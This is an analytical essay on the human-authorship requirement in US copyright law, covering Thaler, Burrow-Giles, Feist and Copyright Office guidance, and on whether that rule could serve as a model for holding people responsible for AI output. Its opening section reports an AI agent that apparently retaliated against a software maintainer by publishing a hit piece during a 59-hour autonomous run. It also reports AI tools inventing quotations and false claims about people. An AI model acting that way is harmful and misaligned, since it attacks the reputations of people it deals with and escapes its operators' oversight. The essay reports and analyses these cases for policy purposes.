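# Human authorship in US copyright law as a model for human responsibility for AI-generated content

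## The copyright rule, the accountability proposals and the question that joins them

In the United States, copyright protects a work only if a human being authored it in the first instance. A federal appeals court applied this human-authorship requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court left it in place on March 2, 2026, when it declined to hear the appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). A purely AI-generated text or picture, meaning one to which no human contributed anything the law would count as authorship, therefore has no copyright owner. Because the rule requires a human being behind a text or picture, it is a natural model to consider for keeping an identifiable person answerable for what AI systems produce.

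Suppose an AI system writes a profile falsely claiming that a local official took money from a builder who wanted a permit, and someone posts it on a town forum. A copyright lawyer would ask who, if anyone, can own the text, while the official would ask who is responsible for it. Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the other, because the text may have no owner, or an owner who had no part in posting it.

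Something close to this happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular library for the programming language Python, closed a code change submitted by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article that attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, The Decoder reported. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity and found that it had run continuously for 59 hours, publishing the article eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, though he could not tell whether its operator had told it to retaliate against people who got in its way. Nobody had claimed the agent when he wrote the post, but the operator came forward later.

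The news site Ars Technica covered the episode and printed quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologized and took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as the ordinary system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with. Both the agent's article and the made-up quotations were AI output, which means anything an AI system produces, whether or not a human shaped it. But only the quotations came with a reporter and a publisher whom readers could find.

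Shambaugh later called for policies to identify AI agents, trace their owners and hold operators liable, and for platforms to have a duty to enforce them. Other accountability proposals are named-person rules, which require a publisher to identify a specific person as accountable for content. All of these proposals start from the position of the person harmed, whereas copyright starts from the position of a person who makes something and wants to keep control of it.

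### What copyright grants

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights over a work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, only the owner may copy the work, distribute it, adapt it into derivative works, and perform or display it in public, or permit others to do so. A work is a piece of expression, such as a poem, a photograph, a computer program or a blog post. It must be original, meaning that a human author created it independently and with at least a small degree of creativity. It must also exist in some lasting form, such as writing or a recording. Copyright covers expression, not the ideas or facts expressed. In the false profile, it could cover at most the wording, not the damaging story about the official and the builder, which anyone could retell in other words.

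The Copyright Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, gives Congress the power to grant these rights. Its stated purpose is "To promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", which Congress is to do by "securing for limited Times to Authors and Inventors the exclusive Right" to their writings and discoveries. The clause describes a reward for producing things and does not mention harm that a writing may do to someone else.

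The author is usually the person who created the work, but works made for hire are a large exception. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, when an employee creates something as part of the job, the law treats the employer as the author, and the same holds for some commissioned works if the parties agree to it in writing. A newspaper company, for example, is the legal author of its staff reporters' articles. Authors can also sell a copyright or leave it to someone in a will. So a work can meet the human-authorship requirement even if the copyright owner is not a human being or wrote none of the text.

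For works created since 1978, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. For works made for hire, and for anonymous and pseudonymous works, it lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever is shorter. A work without copyright is in the public domain, and anyone may use it without permission. Some works enter the public domain when their term runs out, while others, such as a purely AI-generated text, were never under copyright. If the official's profile is such a text, no one can use copyright to stop others from reposting it.

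Copyright arises automatically. Registration is a separate, voluntary step in which the Copyright Office examines a claim and, if it accepts the claim, issues a certificate. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, filed in *Thaler* in January 2026, sets out what registration adds. The owner of a U.S. work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Office has registered the work or refused to. Certain money remedies may require early registration, and the certificate can serve as prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid, meaning a court will accept its validity unless the other side rebuts it.

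The certificate also creates a public record of the work's title, its author, and the name and address of the person claiming the copyright. That record is the nearest thing in the copyright system to a register of who is responsible for a text, but it serves the official's purposes poorly. Registration is voluntary, people register to enforce their own rights, and the special copyright term for anonymous works shows that Congress was willing to protect authors whom the public cannot identify.

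### Senses of "responsible"

The official's question is harder to state precisely than the copyright lawyer's because "responsible" has several meanings. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. Johnson quotes the story in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, a duty that came with his role. He was responsible for the wreck in the sense that he caused it. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to understand and control them. The courts held him responsible, criminally for his negligence and civilly for the loss of life and property. Hart called this last sense liability-responsibility.

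All four senses apply to the captain, but often only some of them do. Johnson points out that a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the crash but may deserve no blame for it. A babysitter has duties to a sleeping child even on an evening when nothing happens, and so is responsible for the child without having caused anything. A toddler who pulls the cloth off a table causes the breakage but lacks the capacity that would make blame appropriate. Someone who did nothing can still be liable. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) gives the example of an insurer that has to pay when a storm damages a house.

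Gardner's main complaint about Hart is that he gave too much weight to penalties and too little to explanation. For Gardner, the basic form of responsibility is the ability to give an account of oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. If a stranger knocks you over in the street, it is fair to ask him why, even if it turns out that someone pushed him. He may owe you an answer and nothing more. Answerability, the duty to explain and justify something to those entitled to ask, is therefore distinct from liability, which is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty such as damages, a fine or a professional sanction. An insurer can be liable for a damaged roof without having any conduct to explain.

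The official might want to know where the story about the builder came from, to have it corrected or to receive damages. A responsible human is an identifiable person who must do at least one of three things: explain the AI output, correct it or bear legal consequences for it. Knowing which company runs the system does not guarantee any of them. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements that he says its AI systems made about him. According to a July 2026 opinion from the Delaware Courts, he had raised the problem in a public post in February 2024, tagging Google's corporate account, its chief executive and a senior director in its AI divisions. The director began following his account, but Starbuck contends that the false statements continued.

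### The responsibility gap

There may also be cases in which no one can fairly be held responsible. The best-known argument for this is in the philosopher Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect, and she accepts responsibility for the results by using the machine as specified. If it departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. A learning machine complicates this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator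 had adjusted itself to the building's traffic and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as the growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility for them justly. He considers having a human expert check each result and answer for it, but rejects this remedy. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, which nobody would need if every such machine could have its own expert.

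Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument is less persuasive about the law. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm caused by its defective product even if it took every possible precaution, so courts already impose liability without the kind of control that Matthias requires. Control may also matter less for some roles. Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* that the responsibility attached to public, institutional roles rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacities. There can therefore be a gap in blame without a gap in liability or answerability.

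His point about checkers is harder to answer. Someone who pastes a one-page profile into a forum can read it first and at least wonder whether the story about the builder is true. An agent like MJ Rathbun, working through the night for 59 hours, appeals to its operator largely because nobody has to read its output as it works.

### Three meanings of "a model"

The proposal to model human responsibility on copyright's human authorship rule is ambiguous. The rule has several functions in copyright law, and a legislature could adopt any one of them without the rest, so each needs to be assessed separately.

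A lawmaker might borrow only the bar on machine authors. In copyright, a machine can never be the legal author, however good its work is, and the Copyright Office refuses to register a claim if it finds that no human being created the work. The equivalent for accountability would be that a machine can never be the one held responsible. Whoever posted the official's profile could not dismiss her by saying that the chatbot was responsible, and a website could not list an AI system as its responsible editor. This rule would exclude machines but would not by itself make any particular person responsible.

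Borrowing the control test would be more ambitious, because the test identifies people. Examiners at the Copyright Office apply it to works made with AI by asking whether a human determined the expressive elements. The Department of Justice quotes the Office's guidance that what matters is the extent of a person's "creative control over the work's expression"; someone who selects or arranges AI-generated material in a creative way may pass. Applied to accountability, the test would make a person answer for AI output if they had determined its expression to the same degree. An investigator would start with the profile and work back to whoever settled its wording and arrangement. The idea has some initial appeal because Matthias also makes responsibility depend on control, but he means control over what a machine does and what follows from it, while the examiners look at control over the form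 of the words. The case for this borrowing depends on how often the same person has both kinds of control, which is a factual question.

Copyright law offers a conditional benefit. Anyone may publish a purely AI-generated text without penalty, but the publisher doesn't get the exclusive rights that a human author's work would have carried. A legislature could copy that structure without involving authorship, by offering a legal advantage only where a human has played a specified role. For instance, it might excuse publishers from a duty to label AI output if a named person has reviewed the text and agreed to take responsibility for it. The person with the false profile could then accept the condition or post without the benefit, depending on how much the benefit was worth to them.

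## Why US copyright law requires a human author

Neither the Constitution nor the Copyright Act of 1976, the current federal statute, defines "author". Judges have had to work out the word's meaning in disputes over champagne brands, a portrait photograph, a telephone directory and a picture that a computer scientist credited to his own software. Only the last was about whether an author must be human, but the modern rule builds on the older cases, which settled what an author must have done.

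### "Writings" and "authors" in the Constitution

In the 1870s federal prosecutors charged several men with offenses involving counterfeit champagne and whiskey trademarks under an act of Congress, and the courts had to decide what gave Congress the power to pass it. One candidate was the Copyright Clause, which covers the "writings" of "authors". In the *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879), the U.S. Supreme Court read "writings" broadly enough to include prints and engravings, but only original ones, "founded in the creative powers of the mind". A trademark did not need that kind of origin. The Court described the typical trademark as the adoption of something that already existed, and a merchant could claim even a plain, old, familiar symbol by being the first to appropriate it for his goods. Adoption, which means taking content that someone or something else made and presenting it as one's own, does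 not make a person an author.

Five years later the Court had to decide whether a photograph has an author. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, made a portrait of Oscar Wilde in January 1882, and a lithographic company put 85,000 copies of it on sale. When Sarony sued, the company replied that a camera mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of it, leaving nothing for an author to do. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), Justice Miller used a dictionary definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin; originator; maker". He held that writings include every form in which an author gives visible expression to the ideas in his mind. In support, he noted that the first Congress gave copyright to maps and charts as well as books in 1790. Photographs were missing from an expanded list of 1802, but probably only because they did not yet exist.

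Miller answered the company's point about the machine with the trial court's findings about what Sarony had done before taking the photograph. Sarony had posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The picture therefore began as Sarony's own conception, and he used the camera to carry it out. Miller conceded that the company might be right about ordinary photographs, but he expressly left that question undecided. Sarony won because he could show which features of the picture came from him, not merely because he operated the camera.

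Miller also drew on *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English case from the previous year. A London firm had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team, and had then registered itself as the author of the picture. The judges held that the author was the employee who took it. One of them described the author as the picture's "effective cause", the person who had put the players in position. The firm lost its suit because it had named the wrong author. American law now treats the employer as the author of work that employees do as part of their jobs.

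A smaller issue in *Burrow-Giles* bears more directly on accountability. Copyright law at the time required each copy to carry a notice with the author's name, the claim of copyright and its date, and the company argued that "Copyright, 1882, by N. Sarony" was inadequate. Miller found it sufficient. Sarony had to identify himself to the public to get control over copying, and anyone the picture offended could also have used the notice to find him. But a photographer who did not care about copying had no reason to print his name, and copyright now arises without any notice.

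The U.S. Supreme Court brought these definitions together in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist wanted the listings for a larger directory covering 11 service areas, and when Rural refused to license them, Feist used them anyway. Its directory contained 1,309 entries identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The copying was clear, so the dispute was over whether copyright protected Rural's listings. Some lower courts had given copyright to compilers of facts for their hard work, under a theory known as "sweat of the brow".

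The justices rejected that theory. They held that originality is a constitutional requirement that comes from the words "authors" and "writings." Two poets who independently write identical poems are both original, but a census taker is not, because she discovers a town's population rather than creating it. Someone who selects or arranges facts creatively can have a copyright in the selection or arrangement, but Rural had listed all its subscribers in alphabetical order. The Court added that the primary purpose of copyright is to promote progress, not to reward labor. By that standard, whoever posted the false profile of the local official could not claim a copyright merely because it took all evening to get the chatbot to produce it.

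It is less clear that these three decisions make human authorship a constitutional requirement. Their references to the mind and to "intellectual conceptions" fit people better than machines. But all the claimants were people or businesses run by people, so the justices had no reason to distinguish humans from anything else. They were distinguishing creation from appropriation, mechanical copying and mere effort. The Copyright Office argues that the Clause itself requires a human author. If so, Congress could not use the Clause to give copyright to purely AI-generated works. Otherwise, the requirement comes from the current statute, which Congress could amend.

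### Laws that do not depend on the Clause

The Copyright Clause gives Congress the power to grant exclusive rights, and its limits apply to that power. A law that makes someone responsible for a text does something different, so it needs another source of authority. In the *Trade-Mark Cases*, the Supreme Court considered two sources of authority separately. After deciding that the Copyright Clause could not support the trademark legislation, the justices asked whether Congress could have passed it under the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade with foreign nations, among the states and with Indian tribes. They held that it could not, because the legislation was not confined to those kinds of trade. But the Court left open whether a narrower law would survive, and federal trademark law has long rested on the Commerce Clause.

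States do not get their powers from the Clause. In 1971 California charged a group of people with 140 counts of copying commercial recordings onto tapes and selling them. Federal copyright did not then protect those recordings, and the defendants argued that California could not protect them either, especially with a law that set no time limit. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a five-justice majority in *Goldstein v. California* (1973), held that the states had kept some of their power in this area and that the phrase "limited Times" restricts only Congress. A state law still has to give way if it conflicts with a federal one, and the 1976 Act has since displaced state common-law copyright. But the reasoning implies that a state doesn't need to find an author before it regulates a text. It could rely on the same general powers it uses to regulate businesses or punish fraud, and require the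 person who posted the official's profile to give a name.

The clearest authority on Congress's side is *United States v. Martignon* (2007), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Jean Martignon, who owned a record shop in Manhattan, was charged with selling bootleg recordings of live performances. A trial judge dismissed the case. He held that the bootlegging statute was in effect a copyright law and that it exceeded the Clause in two ways, since an unrecorded performance is not a "writing" and the ban never expired. The appeals court reinstated the charges. It read the word "securing" in the Clause to mean creating, bestowing or allocating rights, and found that the statute did none of these things. Performers could not transfer any interest under the statute, and only the government could enforce it. The judges compared it to a law against criminal trespass,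 which protects property without deciding who owns it. Congress could therefore rely on the Commerce Clause.

The same reasoning would cover a federal law requiring publishers to identify a responsible human for AI output, since such a law would give nobody a property right in the text. This conclusion extends *Martignon*, whose holding covers only parts of the bootlegging statute. The law would also have to satisfy constitutional requirements beyond the Commerce Clause. The Second Circuit warned that criminal laws on copying could conflict with the First Amendment and due process, and it sent Martignon's free-speech objection back to the trial court. A rule requiring people to put their names to what they publish would face similar objections.

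### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, deliberately brought the courts a question that the older cases had never raised, whether a machine can be an author. According to Judge Millett's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he applied in May 2019 to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the author as the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had invented, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". He named himself only as the claimant, the person who would own the copyright.

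The Copyright Office cited *Burrow-Giles* and refused to register the picture because no human had created it. Thaler asked it to reconsider twice, each time confirming that the picture lacked traditional human authorship and arguing that the Office had no legal basis for requiring it. The Office's Review Board issued its final refusal in February 2022. When Thaler sued, he added that he had instructed and directed the machine himself, but the trial judge would not let him contradict the record he had built. The human behind the picture was easy to identify, since the application named Thaler throughout as the machine's owner and the copyright claimant. He lost because he had disclaimed authorship, and the law required a human author.

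On March 18, 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., affirmed the refusal. The 1976 Act does not define "author", so Millett looked at how Congress used the word in the statute and identified seven features that point to a human being.

| Feature | What the Copyright Act provides | Why a machine does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists | A machine cannot own property |
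| Lifespan | Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine has no life or death in this sense |
| Heirs | After the author's death, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise the author's right to end certain transfers | A machine has no family |
| Signature | An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document | A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one |
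| Domicile | Unpublished works qualify whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither |
| Intention | The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions | A machine has no mind and intends nothing |
| Machines as tools | Provisions on machines treat them as devices that people own, use and repair | The same thing would be both the author and the author's tool |

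These features are not equally persuasive. The provision on domicile makes an author's domicile irrelevant, so it is weak evidence that an author must have one. The court also asserted, without argument, that machines intend nothing. But Millett did not rest the decision on any single feature. She wrote that an author need not have children, a domicile or a conventional signature, and that even the ability to own property has not always been necessary. In the nineteenth century, the doctrine of coverture prevented married women in the United States from owning copyrights, but the law still recognized them as authors. Her example is Mrs. Terhune, whose authorship the Supreme Court acknowledged in an 1892 infringement case.

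The example is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table, since Millett had also written that an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute. She answers that the current Act, taken as a whole, makes being human the necessary condition for authorship, and that the seven features are evidence of that condition. An author with no children or fixed home is still human, and Congress wrote the provisions on heirs and domicile for humans. Machines have none of the seven features, and the court would have had to give about six ordinary words strange new meanings to include them.

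Millett found further support in the history of the Act. The head of the Copyright Office had told Congress in 1966 that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether a human had authored them with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". The Office added a human-origin requirement to its manual in 1973. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study new technology concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument that contributes no authorship. Millett inferred from this history that Congress assumed authors were human when it passed the 1976 Act. The inference is somewhat weak, because the manual's requirement was only three years old in 1976 and the commission did not publish its report until 1978. Thaler's main textual reply was weaker still. He relied on a 2023 dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates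 something", and the court preferred the evidence of the statute to a definition taken out of context.

The decision left two questions open. The court declined to decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, because the Act already settled the case. It also didn't decide whether Thaler was himself the author because he had made and used the Creativity Machine. He had given up that argument at the Copyright Office and tried to revive it on appeal in a single sentence. So the decision doesn't establish that a person in Thaler's position can never be an author. Millett stressed that copyright remains available for works people make with AI, as long as the author is the person and not the machine. The control test and another case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, address how much the person must contribute.

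The Department of Justice opposed Thaler's appeal to the Supreme Court, pointing to how little the case had decided. It also disputed his claim that he owned the picture's copyright because he owned the machine. The Department argued that owning the machine might give him any physical copies it produced, but that the Act separates ownership of an object from ownership of the copyright in the work it contains. The Court had already declined a similar petition in 2023, about whether an AI system can be an inventor under patent law. It declined Thaler's copyright petition in March 2026 without ruling on whether the appeals court was right.

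### Why a corporation can be an author

Thaler's best argument was that if the law can accept a corporation as an author, it can accept a machine. A newspaper company is the legal author of its reporters' articles, even though a corporation has no children or natural lifespan and cannot pose a sitter or arrange the light. Thaler also argued in the alternative that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author of whatever it produced.

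Both arguments depend on the rules for works made for hire. Under the Act, the hiring party "is considered the author" of such a work. Millett put great weight on "considered", which she read to mean that a human creates the work and the law instantly transfers the rights and the status of author to the employer. She reasoned that Congress avoided simply calling a company the "author", and would have written that employers "are" the authors if it had meant that. And if no human has created the work, there is no copyright for an employer to receive.

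Thaler's employment theory also has a more practical flaw. The Department of Justice pointed out that a machine cannot enter an employment relationship or sign an agreement for a commissioned work. The Review Board had already noted that Thaler had no contract with the Creativity Machine.

The court's reading of "considered" has drawn criticism even from people who agree with the outcome. In Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk calls that reading labored. He writes that American statutes have recognized non-human authors since 1909, and that under them the employer is the author from the beginning. The employee who did the writing is never the author in law, so nothing transfers to the employer. Courts sometimes call such an employee an author only "in the colloquial sense". Blaszczyk describes the employer's authorship as a legal fiction and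 sees little point in asking what really happens within it. He also thinks the court gave too little attention to the separate rules Congress wrote for works made for hire on matters such as duration and inheritance.

If he is right, "author" in the Act does not always mean a human being, and some of Millett's seven features are weaker evidence for a human author, since corporations, like machines, have no lifespans or heirs. The result in *Thaler* still holds, because the fiction requires a human being to have created something. An employer becomes the author of an article because an employee wrote it, but Thaler had stated that nobody made his picture.

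The rule therefore requires a human to create the work, but it does not require that person to be named or treated as the author. Under the English decision in *Nottage*, the firm had to name the man who photographed the cricketers. Under the current American rule, a staff photographer can do everything that Sarony did and not be the author, while her employer holds the copyright in its own name. That makes sense if the aim is to settle who may sell the picture, but it does not help someone who wants to ask the photographer a question.

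### The reasons for the rule

Courts and the Copyright Office usually justify the requirement by the incentives that copyright provides. Exclusive rights let authors profit from work that others could otherwise copy cheaply, which encourages them to produce it. A machine doesn't respond to the prospect of profit, so Millett saw no reason to think that denying it authorship would reduce the supply of original works. Thaler replied that the denial discourages the people who build and run creative machines. She answered that they can still seek copyright in works they make with a machine's help. She acknowledged that a machine like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, might one day respond to economic incentives, but left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

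The Copyright Office considered the policy at greater length in a January 2025 report. It had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of which addressed whether AI output should qualify for copyright. Some commenters thought that protecting such material would produce more works and benefit the public. Others feared that a flood of it would weaken people's incentives to create. The Office sided with the second group and concluded that nobody had made the case for extending protection to AI-generated content.

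A machine has no use for the reward that copyright offers, which is a reasonable ground for withholding it, provided that copyright does motivate authors. According to *Posthuman Copyright* (Blaszczyk, 2025), empirical research has repeatedly cast doubt on whether it does. But this argument has no bearing on who should answer for a text that does harm. A victim wants a human to be responsible because a machine cannot apologize, publish a correction from its own sense of duty or pay damages with its own money. These reasons concern the victim's needs, and they would hold even if copyright did nothing to encourage writing.

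Laurel Kilgour, an attorney and research manager at the American Economic Liberties Project, offers a more ambitious justification in *The Founders' Case for Human Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026). She thinks *Thaler* was a sound reading of the statute, but that the human authorship requirement has deeper roots in republican political thought, which holds that people can govern themselves only if knowledge is widespread. The first Copyright Act, of 1790, was titled "An Act for the encouragement of learning". It protected only published works, and required authors to announce them in a newspaper for four weeks. Noah Webster, the dictionary writer, had lobbied the states for copyright laws because he believed they would produce the schoolbooks that a new republic needed.

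Kilgour's central claim is that the activity of creating matters as well as the works it produces. In her view, people who write and invent are better equipped to govern themselves, and harder to subject to arbitrary power, than people who only consume. If the economic rewards for writing go to companies that run machines, she fears, a republic could lose the critical mass of thinking citizens on which it depends. Her theory is consistent with copyright in works made for hire. When an employee writes an article, a person has exercised creative judgment and added to public knowledge, so copyright has served its republican purpose even though a corporation owns it.

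The historical evidence partly supports this. It shows that the founders connected copyright with learning, but not that they meant to exclude non-human authors, since none existed in 1790. Kilgour cites the law professor Jane Ginsburg's observation that every historical justification for copyright presupposes a human creator, and adds that this was no accident. But a presupposition is weaker than a requirement, and a court would have to take a further step to infer the requirement. Kilgour wants Congress to settle the matter by writing the human requirement explicitly into both the Copyright Act and the Patent Act.

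Her reason for the rule is the one closest to a concern with accountability. She objects that broader copyright would concentrate cultural power in institutions that answer to shareholders rather than citizens. But her remedy, withholding copyright, affects only their income. A company that cannot get copyright in its AI-generated articles may find them less profitable, but it can still publish them and does not have to explain their content to anyone.

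Blaszczyk had already given a much less flattering account of the rule in *Posthuman Copyright* (2025), which argues that copyright is suffering a crisis of legitimacy. He says that its doctrines are inconsistent, that its moral justifications no longer match a market in which corporations hold the most valuable rights, and that much of the public regards it as a scheme for extracting money. He argues that courts and officials praise the human author because doing so makes the system look worth defending. He calls this strategy "copyright humanism" and says that for more than a century the law has celebrated individual creators while mainly serving the companies that acquire their rights. He doubts that the human-authorship requirement will protect writers and artists from AI, however broadly or narrowly the courts apply it.

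Blaszczyk does not want machines to be authors, and in the Wolters Kluwer commentary he welcomed the result in *Thaler*. But he argues that its practical effect will be "thin", because in most cases a person can simply replace the machine as the author on the application. Some evidence supports this. According to the Copyright Office, it registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025. But the Office has also refused claims that listed a human author, including one in February 2023 for the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Blaszczyk's criticism is therefore most convincing against the bar on machine authors, which is the part of the rule that *Thaler* enforced. Applicants can comply with that bar by leaving the machine's name off the form, and few besides Thaler have had any reason to include it.

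## How much human control makes a person the author

*Thaler* was a simple case because the applicant had said that no human made the picture. Most people who use AI to write or draw say they contributed something themselves, so examiners have to decide whether the contribution amounts to authorship. They apply the control test, which is whether a human determined the expressive elements of the work. The fullest explanation of the test is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), which also rejects new protection for AI-generated content.

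Expressive elements are the particular words, lines, colors and arrangements that make up a work, as opposed to the idea behind it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. She can expect the poem to mention copyright and sound roughly Shakespearean, but the software determines the rhyme scheme, the structure and the words of each line, so under the control test she is not the poem's author.

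Many uses of AI do not put human authorship in doubt. A film studio might use it to make an actor look younger, or a novelist might ask it for an outline and then write the book herself. The Copyright Office accepts that using AI to assist a human author does not affect the copyright. It considers how someone used a system on a particular occasion, not what kind of system it was.

### Why prompts are not enough

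In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to be authors. The Office sees prompts as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not protect. A prompt may be creative enough to have its own copyright, but that gives the writer no rights in the output.

The Copyright Office relied partly on cases about people who hire others to carry out their plans. A customer who merely describes what a piece of software should do is not a joint author of the program. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a man who had assembled several maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them could be the author of the result, because the printer had only transcribed his expression. By the same logic, a person could be the author of AI output if the system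 only transcribed their expression, and the Office accepts that this might happen one day.

To show that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control to make them authors of the output, the US Copyright Office gave Google's Gemini a long prompt for a picture of a cat. The prompt described a cat wearing glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and it specified the weather, lighting and framing. The picture included the glasses and pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini also filled in what the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, its pose and an out-of-place human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

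Users often revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times before they are satisfied, which the Office calls "re-rolling" the dice. After *Feist*, this effort does not count, and the Office thinks that each new prompt gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Some commenters disagreed, including a Christian publishers' association that compared the persistent prompter to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until the image matches her vision. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, instead compared the prompter to someone who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one on the wall.

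Someone who rewrites a prompt after each result has less influence on the picture than a painter, who makes every mark herself, but more than a gallery visitor, who has no influence on what is hanging there. The Copyright Office does not deny that influence, but holds that influencing a picture falls short of determining what is in it.

For the Copyright Office, authorship depends on how much control a human had, not on whether the outcome was predictable. Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where the paint would land on his paintings, but he was still their author. The Office points out that he chose the colors, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and used his own body to carry out those choices.

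This part of the test depends on how the software works, which can change. The Office says it might reach a different conclusion if new systems give users more control over expression. It adds that control could shrink if systems automatically rewrite users' prompts. Examiners would therefore need to know how a tool worked when the applicant used it, and can't rely on a fixed rule about prompts.

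### Three contributions that count

People can still author part of a work made with AI, and the Office recognizes three ways to do so. One is to give the system their own expression, which must remain perceptible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing from it, gave the drawing to an AI system, and prompted it for a photorealistic picture of a young cyborg woman. The output, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed the lighting, the shadows and the realistic rendering, and the Office registered the rest in March 2023.

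Another applicant had an AI system apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph. The Office's Review Board upheld the refusal to register the resulting picture, *Suryast*, in December 2023. The applicant had contributed a copyrightable photograph, just as Kashtanova had contributed a copyrightable drawing, but the U.S. Copyright Office explains that the photograph was not clearly visible in the result. Authorship depends on how much of a person's own expression remains in the output.

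The same rule applies to text. Suppose the person who posted the false profile of the local official had written it in the first person and asked a chatbot to change it to the third person. Most of his sentences would still be recognizable, and he could claim authorship of them. If he had typed only the accusation and asked for 500 words, none of the wording would be his, though the accusation would have come from him.

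A person can also be the author of a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material. Kashtanova's earlier comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, is the standard example. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Kashtanova made the pictures by trial and error with the image generator Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office refused to register the pictures, but it issued a new registration covering Kashtanova's text and the way the book combined text and pictures on each page.

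Choosing the best of several hundred AI-generated pictures does not give a person a copyright, but choosing 20 and putting them in order may. That copyright covers only the choice and the order, and anyone may copy the individual pictures. The Copyright Office also generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements, because the selection is too slight.

The third way is to modify AI output enough that the changes are themselves original. Someone might rewrite a generated article or repaint part of a generated image. Midjourney lets users mark a region of a picture and use a new prompt to regenerate only that region, for example to turn a meadow trail into a stream. The Office says that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the changes are enough depends on the case.

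Kent Keirsey, who heads the AI image company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by starting with a generated picture, then repeatedly marking parts of it and having the software fill them in again, keeping the results he wanted. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. The decision shows how much can depend on the method. The images in *Zarya* also came from prompts, but Keirsey also decided, part by part, what went where within a single picture.

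### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen, who won a state fair art competition with an AI-generated image, has brought the main court challenge to the control test. In September 2022 he applied to register the image, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, naming himself as the sole author. The application did not mention AI, and the Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney.

The U.S. Copyright Office gives Allen's account of his method in its brief. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Each prompt produced a grid of four pictures, and he could pick one and ask for four variations on it. Once he found a picture acceptable, he enlarged it, corrected flaws and adjusted details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another program. He would not disclose his prompts, but he said they covered the subject, type of scene, tone, colors, composition and era of the style.

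The examiner agreed that Allen had added creative work of his own after generating the image with Midjourney, and offered to consider registering that work if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. Allen refused because he wanted the copyright in the whole image. The Office denied his application and both of his requests for reconsideration, so he sued.

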